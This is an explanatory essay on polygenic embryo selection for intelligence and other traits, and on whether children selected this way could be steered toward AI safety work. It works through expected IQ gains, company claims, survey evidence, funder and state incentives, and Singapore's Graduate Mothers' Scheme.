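# Who could steer biologically enhanced people toward AI safety work

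## What embryo selection offers and why nobody assigns the children to a career

Embryo selection means choosing which embryo to implant during in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs outside the body. Clinics have long tested embryos for serious inherited disorders. Since 2025 a few American companies have also sold parents a prediction of each embryo's intelligence. Some people who fear advanced AI are particularly interested in that service. They doubt that today's researchers can solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and hope that more intelligent people will.

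The hope depends on what those people choose to do. A gifted adult can go into "safety work", which here covers alignment research and other research or policy work meant to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. They can also choose surgery, law, or capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. "Steering" means any deliberate act that makes a person more likely to take up a particular kind of work, from informing them to compelling them. An "enhanced person" is someone who began as an embryo that others selected or edited for higher expected intelligence; the term does not imply greater worth.

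### From embryo to score

In IVF, a woman takes hormones for weeks so that several eggs ripen at once. A doctor removes the eggs in minor surgery, the laboratory fertilises them, and the doctor later transfers an embryo to the uterus. According to Scott Alexander's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025), a couple may get as many as ten embryos, the process costs about $15,000 in America, and any step may fail and force them to start again. Doctors at first picked whichever embryo looked healthiest. For a genetic test, the clinic takes a few cells, often only five to ten, from the tissue that will become the placenta, and a laboratory reads their DNA.

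A test for cystic fibrosis looks at one gene, but intelligence is influenced by thousands of genetic variants, each with a very small effect. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of large numbers of adults. A polygenic score adds up the estimates for all the variants one person carries. In *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev, a critic of the industry, describes the score as a weighted sum or something very close to one. Gusev also notes that across 813 traits in UK Biobank, a large British research database, the average score accounted for only 1.6% of the variation.

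Scores built from unrelated adults also pick up the effects of family background. Children of prosperous, educated parents inherit their parents' variants and grow up with their parents' money and books, so a variant can be associated with high test results without affecting the child's own brain. Although this is no problem for predicting results in a population, it matters a great deal to a couple choosing among ten embryos that would all grow up in the same home. Only the direct effects of genes can distinguish those embryos, and researchers measure these effects by comparing siblings. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* describes one such study, which used twins followed from age seven to 26 to separate prediction within families from prediction between them. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, also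 cautions patients that scores work less well among relatives than in the general population and that nobody has fully tested them in embryos.

### How many points

A short formula gives the approximate gain in IQ over an embryo picked at random:

gain ≈ E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here n is the number of embryos, and R² is the share of the population's variance in IQ that the score explains through direct genetic effects. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, which measures how widely scores spread around the average of 100. E(n) is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution falls, on average. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten.

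We divide the variance by two because siblings share much of their parents' DNA. Gusev's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* notes that the genetic variance among one couple's children is half the variance in the population. With an R² of 0.10, the score explains a tenth of the variance of IQ, which is 15 squared, or 225. That tenth is 22.5, and half of it, 11.25, remains among siblings. The square root of 11.25 is 3.35 points, so the best of ten embryos should be about 5 points (1.54 × 3.35) above the average one.

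| Embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. Going from ten to twenty adds about one point at an R² of 0.10, and Gusev regards even ten healthy embryos as optimistic. A more predictive score helps more, but the gain is proportional to the square root of R², so doubling the gain requires a score that explains four times as much variance.

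The formula also assumes that parents rank embryos by predicted IQ alone and that the top embryo becomes a child. In the worked case, the expected gain drops from 5.2 points to about 3.4 if the top embryo fails to implant and the clinic transfers the runner-up, or if the parents choose the runner-up for its lower cancer risk. The gain is also smaller where people tend to marry partners of similar ability, because the siblings' scores differ less.

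Five points is a small change in one person. Gusev notes that the same person's score moves by 8 points on average between two tests taken 30 days apart, so no family could tell from a single child whether the selection had worked. The effect would show only in averages over many children, and nobody has yet measured the adult intelligence of anyone chosen this way, because the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected by polygenic score only in 2021.

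### What Herasight and Nucleus claim

Estimates of the IQ gain from embryo selection have risen as polygenic scores have improved. Gwern Branwen calculated in *Embryo selection* that the best score of 2016 would yield about 3 points from ten embryos, and that selection on common variants could yield at most 9. Herasight entered the market in 2025 claiming gains of 6 to 9 points, with 6 for selection among five embryos. Alexander estimates that 6 points is about a quarter of the gap between an average person and an average Ivy League student.

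Herasight's supporting paper, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), provides the data to check that range. The company's researchers compared 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank. After they removed everything that siblings share, a polygenic score one standard deviation higher went with a result 0.355 standard deviations higher on a short reasoning test. Squaring 0.355 gives an R² of about 0.13, and the formula then yields 4.4 points from five embryos and 5.8 from ten.

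The test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck and inattention affect its results. This makes the genetic score look less predictive than it is. After correcting for this and adding a second group of siblings, the researchers estimated the direct effect on underlying ability at 0.448, or an R² of 0.20. That gives a gain of 5.5 points from five embryos and 8.9 from twenty, close to the company's range.

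Correcting for test noise is standard practice, and it is appropriate here because an embryo's genes affect ability, not luck on a single test. The correction also explains much of the gap between Herasight's estimate and Gusev's. Gusev estimated a gain of 6 points from ten embryos, assuming that a score of this type could explain at most 14% of the variation among siblings, but that limit was based on uncorrected test results. Outsiders still cannot reproduce Herasight's score because the company keeps its method secret, and the figures hold best for families of European descent. In the paper's American sample, the score kept 66% of its effect among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans. If the direct effect shrinks by the same proportion, the gain from ten embryos falls from 7.3 points to less than 5 in both groups.

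Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, presented new models in September 2026 and published a larger number. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports the company's calculation that, in a set of ten embryos, 14.3 IQ points would separate the highest predicted score from the lowest. But parents who skip the test implant an embryo chosen at random with respect to intelligence, which on average is an average one. By Nucleus's own method, the top embryo's projected advantage over that average is 7.2 points. An R² of 0.19, about what Nucleus reports for its model, gives almost exactly these figures in the formula above. The two companies are therefore making much the same claim, and Nucleus's number is larger because it measures the gain from the lowest-scoring embryo instead of the average one.

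That month the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, found that Nucleus's marketing had overstated its accuracy for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). Nucleus said it would appeal. The Division concluded that the company had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. An average gain of 7 points is compatible with that finding, since a score can help on average and still often rank two siblings wrongly. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine went further in December 2025, saying that the evidence is too weak for any clinic to offer polygenic screening and that selection for traits such as intelligence falls outside reproductive medicine.

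### Why some people want this for AI safety

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has followed the subject for more than a decade. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) announced a study of embryo selection for cognitive enhancement by Carl Shulman, then a research fellow there, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, MIRI now argues that alignment is probably solvable in principle but looks far beyond what today's researchers could get right on the first critical try. Smarter researchers might recognise their own blind spots and succeed. It also calls humans "pre-aligned" because they share basic motives, other people can usually follow their reasoning, and there is some chance of distinguishing kind people from ruthless ones. If even these researchers couldn't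 solve alignment, they might still devise better treaties and institutions, or speed up science and medicine so much that there was no longer an excuse for rushing to build superhuman AI.

MIRI envisions people "one or two steps beyond Einstein", and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher who now works on increasing human intelligence, writes of gains of 30 or 50 IQ points. Selecting once among ten embryos produces a far smaller gain. Both look to later techniques, such as repeated editing or selection over several laboratory generations of cells. Embryo selection today can still raise the number of people at the top of the range. Among ten thousand children of parents of average ability, a gain of 5 points would raise the number above IQ 145 from about 13 to about 35.

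Benson-Tilsen's main argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) is that the world lacks the ideas to avoid disaster. A system that wreaks havoc is easier to build than one that reliably benefits people. Someone trying to build powerful AI can also fail many times and learn from each failure, whereas the first truly dangerous system may leave no second attempt. Hard thinking in advance is especially useful for such problems, so extra intelligence should help safety more than it helps recklessness. He adds that smarter leaders of AI companies would see the danger sooner, and that if many obviously brilliant people warned against the technology, others would find it harder to keep building it.

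In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he also lists arguments against his own position, though he notes that he does not believe all of them. One is that capabilities research may make better use of talent than alignment research, because it offers quick experiments, partly working systems to improve and room for many people to work in parallel. Alignment offers little feedback and requires patience, humility and caution as well as IQ. Capabilities research also pays well and carries prestige, so children who grew up hearing warnings about AI might still choose it for the salary. In the earlier essay, he answers that if society sends its cleverest people into dangerous work, that is itself a central and very hard problem, and solving it may take more brainpower.

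The need for ideas shows how much good enhanced people could do in safety work, but not that they would choose to do it. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's post objected that millions of people already have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the risks of AI. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the objection had force. He guessed that it raises the value of influencing other traits, for instance through good parenting, and of giving such children a healthy intellectual environment.

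Benson-Tilsen assumes general access to the technology, although supporters could avoid the difficulty if they could reserve it for families with good intentions. He thinks restricting it would be largely infeasible and morally fraught. In his view, anyone with an effective method has a strong duty to share it, and a group that kept it for its own favourites would provoke justified conflict. Parents already use the same techniques to lower their children's risk of disease, which gives the public a fair claim to equal access once the expensive early stage is over. He also assumes general access because an argument that holds when everyone can use the technology is stronger than one that holds only for a chosen few.

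The barrier at present is money. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) found prices of up to $50,000, not including IVF. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* gives a price of $5,999 for the service Nucleus launched in June 2025. Only 2 to 3% of American babies come from IVF. Alexander expects IVF to stay expensive longest because its price has barely fallen in 25 years, although Israel pays for it and other governments could. Herasight says its newer method spares clinics the specialised laboratory work that polygenic tests used to require, which would remove another obstacle. High prices exclude many people regardless of whether they would like their child to work on AI safety.

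### Who decides what

The screening company first chooses which traits to score, how to present the results and what to charge. Orchid Health, in California, reports only health risks, Herasight adds IQ and height, and Nucleus adds eye colour and left-handedness. The United States has few rules on these choices. *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) calls the technology dangerously underregulated, and there is no agreed standard of accuracy that a score must meet before a company may sell it. But the company's clients pick the embryo, and the company has no further part in the child's life once a pregnancy begins.

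Parents decide whether to buy embryo screening, which embryo to transfer and, for about eighteen years, much of the child's surroundings, but they do not control the result. The score leaves most of the variation in intelligence unexplained, and its effect on what a person will care about is unknown. Some parents might choose embryos for other traits that could favour safety work. The clients NPR interviewed had ordinary motives. One man with Type 1 diabetes wanted to spare his child the disease. Another feared Alzheimer's and also hoped, with his wife, for the smartest children possible. None of them mentioned a career or a mission for their children.

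Parents also do not maximise IQ as the formula assumes. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight explains why most of them do not just take the embryo with the highest predicted score. A survey experiment suggests that intelligence still matters a lot to them. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reports that 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits, and that when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. But parents who only want to avoid a low IQ, and are not hoping for a genius, may be content with any embryo in the upper half.

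The grown child chooses what to study, which jobs to seek and when to leave them. A contract between a company and a couple cannot bind their child, who was not a party to it. Employers decide which jobs exist and what they pay. For example, a safety institute decides how many researchers to hire, and an AI company decides what to offer the same candidates. But employers cannot hire people who never apply. They also see a candidate's work, not an embryo's score from 25 years earlier, so they would compete for an enhanced person as they do for anyone else with the same ability.

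The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an arrangement of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his "genetic supermarket", prospective parents order the traits they want for their children, within certain moral limits. Nozick thought a great virtue of this system was that nobody centrally decides what future human beings will be like. Today's market is far cruder, since parents can choose only among the embryos they produce, but it also has no central planner. This is an obstacle for anyone who hopes to produce many more safety researchers, because each couple chooses for its own reasons and the child later chooses a career.

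### A simple count

Four numbers give the size of the result:

people in safety work = N × r × a × s

N is the number of enhanced people, r the share of them who become researchers, a the share of those researchers who work on AI, and s the share of those AI researchers who do safety work. No one has data on r, a or s, so the values here are invented. If N is 10,000, r is 5%, a is 20% and s is 10%, then 500 people become researchers and 100 of them work on AI. Of those 100, ten do safety work and 90 do other AI work, much of which may add to capabilities.

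| Change | In safety work | In other AI work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 |
| Double a | 20 | 180 |
| Double s | 20 | 80 |

Doubling a, say by making AI more attractive to young scientists, doubles the number of safety researchers to 20 but also adds 90 people to other AI work. Doubling N or r has the same effect. Doubling s also produces 20 safety researchers, but it does so by moving ten people out of other AI work. Either change is welcome if capabilities work does no harm, but if that work is dangerous, the net effect depends on how much good one safety researcher does compared with the harm from one person in other AI work. For the whole group to do more good than harm, that ratio must exceed 9 when s is 10%, but only 4 when s is 20%.

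This arithmetic is why steering matters to MIRI and Benson-Tilsen's case. More births raise N, and higher intelligence probably raises r, but neither changes the ratio of safety work to the rest.

The count gives all researchers equal weight, although the hope is for a few extraordinary ones, and a single person who solved alignment would outweigh any number of average colleagues. It doesn't subtract the children who would have gone into AI if the same parents had used randomly chosen embryos. The count also excludes the indirect benefits Benson-Tilsen describes, such as a better-informed public and less appetite for risky technology.

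### Time

A child conceived in 2027 will turn 25 around 2052. In late 2026 AI systems already prove theorems that had gone unproved for generations and do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them, so the decisive years may be over before that child leaves school. Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this, and he considers the genetic route almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people across the board, arrives within 15 years. But he gives substantial probability both to its arrival within ten years and to its taking many decades, and his argument depends on the slower cases. If the chance of AGI arriving is 5% each year, the chance that it has still not arrived after 25 years is about 28%. At 10% a year, it is about 7%. He calculates that a solution that comes after 40 years instead of 50 lowers the total risk by about five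 percentage points at the 5% rate and by about one at the 10% rate. He also argues that a political pause in AI development would be wasted unless someone used the time to prepare a lasting solution. For a child conceived in 2027 to matter in the way he hopes, either AI progress must slow down on its own or governments must hold it back for about 25 years.

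## Choosing embryos for traits that might favour safety work

Parents can rank embryos by any trait for which someone has built a polygenic score. If a score could predict who will take up safety work, parents could begin steering their children toward it before birth. Unlike selection for intelligence, selection on this score would raise the share of AI researchers who choose safety.

### A genetic study of people who work on existential risk

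The most direct proposal came from a participant in an online discussion of embryo selection and alignment. Geneticists would compare the DNA of people who work to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) with that of people whose work increases it. Clinics could then score embryos on the variants that differ between the two groups.

The proposer immediately listed objections to the idea. Nobody has studied how heritable the tendency is. A useful score for most traits requires data from at least half a million people, so geneticists would have to study a substitute trait. Few parents would want the score, because only people who already worry about existential risk would choose an embryo for this purpose.

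The history of personality research supports the figure of half a million. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) report in *Personality Genomics* that a 2010 study of 4,000 Italians found no variant reliably linked to any major personality trait, and neither did the first studies to pool tens of thousands of people. Studies began to find reliable links in samples of more than 100,000, but found many only at about half a million.

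A study of a profession needs even more people than these totals suggest, because its statistical power depends mostly on the smaller group. Geneticists express this as an effective sample size:

effective sample = 4 / (1/members + 1/non-members)

In a genetic study comparing safety researchers with other people, the effective sample size can never exceed four times the number of safety researchers, however many other people take part. If 3,000 safety researchers gave their DNA, the study would have less power than one with 6,000 safety researchers and 6,000 other people. An effective sample of half a million would require at least 125,000 safety researchers, far more than the field employs.

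Safety researchers also cluster in a few cities, universities and social circles, so a study could pick out genetic variants that are common in those circles but have no effect on anyone's choice of work. Comparing researchers with their siblings would remove most of this error, but the siblings would also have to agree to take part.

In response to the objection about parents, another participant said that people who worry about AI could be among the first to use embryo selection. That would supply some customers, but even without selection their children would inherit whatever genetic tendency the parents have, and would probably hear about the danger at home. The proposer concluded that genetics could not replace persuading people that AI is a serious threat.

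### Interests, personality and altruism

Too few safety researchers can be studied, so a score would have to predict something more common, such as interest in science or concern for others. The first thing to know about such a trait is its heritability, the share of its variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Twin studies estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people.

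For example, researchers had twins play a game in which one player entrusts money to another and hopes to get some back. Among Americans, the decisions of identical twins correlated at 0.13 and those of fraternal twins at 0.07. Doubling the difference gives a rough heritability of 12%. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms*, a review, gives the full estimates as 10% for the American twins and 20% for the Swedish twins, with a margin of error of 3% to 38% for the Swedish estimate.

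A polygenic score explains less of the variation in a trait than a twin study would suggest, because it usually adds up only the separate effects of common variants. Rare variants and interactions between genes contribute to the twin figure but not to the score. Geneticists can estimate how much all the common variants explain together, and this smaller figure is the most a score built from them could explain, even with unlimited data.

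The best evidence on vocational interests comes from *Genetic associations with educational fields* (Cheesman, Anapaz and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites twin studies in which the estimated heritability of choosing science and technology subjects at school was about 60%. The researchers linked the DNA of 463,134 people in Finland, Norway and the Netherlands to official records of what they had studied. Common genetic variants explained 7% of the variation on average across ten broad fields, and 14% for natural sciences, mathematics and statistics. The average fell to 4% when the researchers accounted for how long people had stayed in education.

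The scores that Cheesman and colleagues built from these data predicted very little. Among 36,501 Dutch adults, the best score explained about 0.5% of the variation in who had studied arts and humanities, and the score for natural sciences and mathematics explained about 0.3%. The effects looked similar within families, but only those for arts and engineering remained statistically significant.

Field of study is also a poor substitute for safety work, because a degree in mathematics or computing can lead just as easily to capabilities work. *Genetic basis of STEM occupational choice and regional economic performance* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a genetic study of having a technical job in 178,976 British people, and a score for that trait has the same problem. Selecting on either score might make a child slightly more likely to work on AI, without changing the chance that an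 AI researcher chooses safety. Cheesman and colleagues add that the genetic associations could change if the social setting did. Their records end in 2018, when AI safety was a tiny profession, and a child conceived in 2027 will choose among jobs that may not exist yet.

Personality might distinguish safety researchers from their colleagues a little better. Psychologists usually describe it with the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. According to Schwaba and colleagues, the heritability of these traits is 30 to 60% in twin studies, but common genetic variants explain only about 10% of the variation. Polygenic scores for the traits predict differences between siblings as well as between strangers. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* cites earlier work with a similar result: family background inflated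 the accuracy of scores for cognitive ability but not for personality. The scores would therefore lose little accuracy when parents compared their own embryos, but they predict personality only weakly.

None of the five traits clearly favours safety work. Conscientiousness includes diligence and responsibility, which are equally useful to someone building more powerful AI. Agreeableness includes compassion, but also trust and respectfulness, which could make it harder for a safety researcher to tell an employer that a profitable product is too dangerous to release. Agreeableness could also lead a child away from the relevant subjects. Cheesman and colleagues found that the genetic variants associated with technical fields, as opposed to teaching and health care, are also associated with lower agreeableness (genetic correlation −0.37).

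Altruism is closer to what the supporters want, but estimates of its heritability depend heavily on the method. In *Genetic and Environmental Structure of Altruism Characterized by Recipients*, Ando and Kawamoto (2021) asked 461 pairs of adult Japanese twins how often they helped relatives, friends and strangers, and attributed 51% of the variation to genes. *AVPR1A Variant Associated with Preschoolers' Lower Altruistic Behavior* cites a figure of 31% for adult twins' donations to a charity. In *Real-life helping behaviours in North America*, Primes and Fieder (2018) estimated that common genetic variants explain 11% of the variation in helping among 10,713 Americans.

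People who help their neighbours or give to charity do not necessarily care about risks to people they will never meet, so even a good altruism score might not measure the motive that matters here. Parents also have reason to be wary of any company that offers to test for a single "altruism gene". The study of preschoolers linked one gene to how generously they behaved, but Schwaba and colleagues note that nearly all early claims of this type about personality failed when other researchers repeated the work.

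### What a weak score can do

Suppose a score explained 1% of the variation in some trait that favours safety work, an R² of 0.01. That is about twice the R² of the best Dutch score for field of study. The formula used for intelligence also works here, but it gives the gain in standard deviations instead of IQ points. With ten embryos, the expected gain is 1.54 × √(0.01/2), or 0.11 standard deviations.

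As with intelligence, the shift matters most at the extremes. If only the top 1% of the population has enough of the trait to go into safety work, the shift raises the number of children above that threshold from 100 to about 133 in every 10,000.

| Variation the score explains (R²) | Gain from ten embryos, in standard deviations | Share above the top-1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.06 | 1.2% |
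| 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 1.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 2.4% |

The last row assumes a personality score at the limit for scores based on common variants. Selection with such a score would more than double the number of children above the threshold, but nearly 98% of the selected children would still fall below it.

The parents in this example ignore intelligence. If they instead give equal weight to the new score and an uncorrelated score for intelligence, each gain shrinks by a factor of √2, because the embryo with the best total is rarely the best on either score. With an intelligence score that has an R² of 0.10, the expected gain in IQ falls from about 5.2 points to 3.6, and the gain in the other trait falls from 0.11 standard deviations to 0.08.

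Selecting embryos equally for intelligence and a trait that might favour safety work would produce slightly fewer people high in both than selecting for intelligence alone. If the two traits are unrelated in the population, about 13 or 14 people in a million would have an IQ above 145 and also be in the top 1% for the other trait without any selection. Selecting for intelligence alone raises this to about 35, while weighting the two traits equally raises it to only about 32. Giving the second trait a smaller weight would avoid the loss but add almost nothing.

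This result depends on the second score being weak. If its R² were also 0.10, weighting the two scores equally would produce more people with both qualities than selecting for intelligence alone. Until the second score improves that much, a couple who wanted to produce a safety researcher would do about as well by selecting only for intelligence and leaving the child's motives to other influences.

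### What parents say they would choose

Surveys suggest that many parents would use embryo selection to give their child an advantage. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023, *Science*) surveyed 6,823 Americans in January 2022. They asked each person about one of three services: polygenic embryo screening, gene editing, or a preparation course for the SAT, an American university admissions test. Each person said whether the service was morally acceptable and how likely they would be to use it to improve a child's chance of attending a top-100 university.

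The service would raise the chance modestly, from 3% to 5%. Respondents were told to assume that it was free. For the two genetic services, they were also told to assume that the service was safe and that they were already having IVF.

| Service | No moral objection | Average stated likelihood of use |
|---|---|---|
| SAT course | 76% | 69% |
| Embryo screening | 58% | 43% |
| Gene editing | 41% | 34% |

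Of the respondents, 38% said they were more likely than not to use embryo screening. The average likelihood was 48% both among people under 35, who are the most likely customers, and among people with a university degree. The researchers told some respondents that nine in ten people having babies used screening, and others that one in ten did. Those who heard the higher figure rated their own likelihood five points higher, so demand might grow as the practice spreads.

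A place at a leading university benefits the child and pleases the family, whereas safety work mostly benefits other people. Meyer and colleagues did not ask whether parents would select for a trait that mostly benefits others. The nearest evidence concerns antisocial behaviour, one of four attributes in the survey experiment that Dolan reported. The study itself, *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, 2026), distinguished between wanting genetic information and using it.

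They divided the American participants into two groups. The first group, of 735 people, said whether they would test embryos for each attribute. The other 732 received the information without having to ask for it, and chose between pairs of embryos. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* (2026) gives the results:

| Attribute | Would test for it | Drop in chance of choosing an embryo with a raised risk |
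|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

People were less willing to test for antisocial behaviour than for low IQ, but once they had the information, they avoided antisocial behaviour slightly more than low IQ. A parallel study of 623 adults in China found the same pattern, with somewhat larger drops. Edmond Awad, who led the research, called this deliberate ignorance, in which people feel uneasy asking for such information but act on it when they have it.

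If real parents behave in the same way, a screening company could change which embryos they choose by printing a score for antisocial behaviour beside the one for IQ, even if few clients had asked for it. But the participants' choices were hypothetical, and the researchers presented every risk in the same clear format. The Uehiro Oxford Institute acknowledges that real scores for behaviour predict far less within families than these scenarios implied.

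The wording of survey questions also matters. Awad and colleagues asked about avoiding low IQ and antisocial behaviour, whereas earlier surveys, which found less support, had asked about selecting for high IQ and prosocial behaviour. Parents who would reject an embryo with a raised risk of antisocial behaviour may not want an unusually altruistic child. Some might even fear that such a child would sacrifice too much for others.

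This reluctance matters less to those who would use selection to prevent harm. Some people concerned with existential risk want to select against psychopathy and sadism because a brilliant person with either could do great damage. If a future score explained 4% of the variation in psychopathy, choosing among ten embryos would lower the children's average psychopathy by about 0.22 standard deviations. The share of children more than two standard deviations above the population average would fall from 2.3% to 1.3%. That might make enhanced people less dangerous as a group, but people without cruel tendencies could still choose any career.

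### Free selection with a condition

If parents will not choose such traits unprompted, someone else could pay them to. The idea arose in a discussion of *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026), a post in which Benson-Tilsen urged effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, to fund the genetic enhancement of intelligence. Riccardo Zucco replied that people should fear "unaligned" superintelligent humans as well as unaligned AI, because strong emotions, tribal loyalties and biases drive human behaviour. Zucco wanted research on moral enhancement, such as greater empathy and compassion, alongside work on intelligence.

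Zucco then imagined a charity that offers free enhancement. Parents could have the cognitive enhancement only if they also accepted a moral one, a condition he called "bundling". They could refuse, so it would not be a mandate, but the financial incentive would encourage them to agree.

A foundation might pay for IVF and embryo screening on the condition that the couple rank their embryos on intelligence and empathy together. A couple who could not otherwise afford the service would have reason to accept, since they could expect a gain of 3.6 IQ points under the assumptions above. A couple with enough money could decline, rank their embryos by intelligence alone and expect a gain of 5.2 points. The condition would therefore mainly affect poorer families, although wealth has no obvious connection with how much moral improvement a child needs.

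The foundation would also struggle to enforce its terms. No decent funder would make a woman transfer an embryo she did not want. The foundation could pay for a report that showed only the combined ranking, but parents who obtained the DNA data could take the data to another company and see the separate scores. The condition would work best with couples who already agreed with it, and many of them would have chosen the same embryo anyway.

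Zucco acknowledged that it would be hard to say who defines moral improvement, and that the scheme risked paternalism. In practice, whoever chose the score and its weight would define it. A foundation worried about AI might reward caution about new technology, one that expected AI to cure diseases might see that caution as a fault, and a religious charity might prefer obedience. All of them would have to use existing scores, which geneticists build largely from questionnaires about personality and everyday behaviour.

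Those scores don't settle the moral question either. Schwaba and colleagues report that the genetic associations with agreeableness vary more between groups of people than those with the other Big Five traits. They suggest that cultures may differ in what they consider disagreeable, and give the hypothetical example that Americans might judge sarcasm more harshly than the British do. A funder could therefore select for one country's idea of good manners and mistake it for a universal moral improvement.

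Benson-Tilsen prefers to leave the choice of traits to parents. He generally avoids the word "enhancement" here because it seems to assume an agreed standard of what is better, which he regards as central to eugenics. He also opposes paying certain types of people to have children or not to have them. Bundling would instead pay for a certain type of child, but someone other than the parents would still have to set the standard.

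A funder could avoid much of this difficulty by paying for screening without conditions and giving parents honest information about any scores for moral traits. That would respect the parents' choice, but it would have little effect on the children's careers unless many parents wanted those traits and the scores became much better at predicting them.

### When the state pays

A government could offer free embryo selection to far more families than any foundation could. One critic of Benson-Tilsen's post warned that the people who develop a technology have little say in its later use, which would be decided by the public in a democracy and by a few rulers in a dictatorship. Benson-Tilsen agreed that good intentions were not enough, and said he wanted a liberal and diverse democracy to develop and use the technology first.

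In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom, who had studied embryo selection with Shulman, thought that countries with long-term population policies, perhaps China or Singapore, might promote selection for intelligence, and that other countries would then face pressure to follow. He also warned that governments might offer incentives to select for docility, obedience and conformity among everyone outside the ruling clan, to make their societies more stable.

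Such a policy would be bad for safety work even if it also raised intelligence. A docile researcher is less likely to refuse an order to release a dangerous system, or to tell the public when officials ignore a warning. Weak scores limit this danger for now, because no ruler would notice a shift of 0.11 standard deviations. Better scores would make the effect larger, and it could build up over several generations of the policy.

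Singapore offers a precedent for state influence over which children are born, although its policies targeted parents rather than embryos. In 1983 the prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, complained that women with degrees were having fewer children than women with little schooling. He believed intelligence was mostly inherited and feared the country would run short of talent. In 1984 the government introduced the Graduate Mothers' Scheme, which gave children priority for places at sought-after primary schools if their mother was a graduate with at least three children. The government also increased tax relief for educated mothers, and offered poorer women with little education S$10,000 if they agreed to be sterilised after their first or second child.

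Only a small group could use the school priority, because few women had both a degree and three children. Many Singaporeans resented the scheme, including some of the graduate women it was supposed to reward. In the December 1984 general election, the ruling party's share of the vote fell from about 78% to 65%, and many observers thought the scheme had contributed. The government withdrew the school priority in 1985. By then, few children conceived because of the scheme could have been born, so it provides almost no evidence on whether such inducements work.

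Singapore's experience does show how quickly people can turn against a policy that ranks families by their supposed genetic quality. The school priority was especially provocative because a place for one child meant one fewer for another. Free embryo screening for every couple would take nothing comparable from other families, and might be far more popular. A subsidy only for couples who selected traits the government wanted would be closer to Singapore's policy, since officials would again decide which children the country needed. Singapore's voters could punish their government for that decision, but people under the kind of ruler Bostrom feared could not use elections to stop it.

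## Raising a child for a purpose

Parents have many years to explain their worries to a child. If people who fear advanced AI are among the first to use embryo selection, their children will hear the case for safety work at home. Supporters hope these children will favour safety, even though nobody can yet usefully select embryos for that inclination.

### The first customers

A participant in the online discussion of embryo selection and alignment based this hope on how slowly the technology would spread. If AGI is very far off, most people will eventually use selection, and the alignment field will benefit along with everyone else. If AGI arrives in the second half of this century, only a small group of early users will have grown children by then. Those families' attitudes would matter far more than public opinion, so supporters should make sure that the early group includes people who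 understand the alignment problem.

Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded Genomic Prediction, told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that some of his clients want to create smarter humans who will make AI safe, according to The Daily Beast's *Silicon Valley Parents Are Spending $50,000 to Screen Embryos for IQ*. Law in Action's *Silicon Valley Has Best Genes for Embryos*, which reproduces part of the Journal's report, traces this motive to the rationalists, a community in Berkeley, California, that formed around an online forum with a strong interest in the dangers of AI.

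Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a three-day conference in June 2025 at Lighthaven, a former hotel that serves as a base for the rationalists. About 100 people came, and the programme included the experiences of exceptionally gifted children. The Berkeley Genomics Project organised the conference, and its co-founder, Benson-Tilsen, wanted interested parents to learn about the science there. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he spent seven years working on alignment at MIRI before concluding that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve it, and that he now hopes some of the enhanced children will.

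Nobody has counted the customers who share that hope, and other customers in the same region want different things. One man interviewed by Fortune (2025) had waited five years for Herasight's technology so that he could screen embryos for mental health. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly plans to screen for autoimmune disease, which kept his grandmother at home, and would like any sons to be slightly taller than he is.

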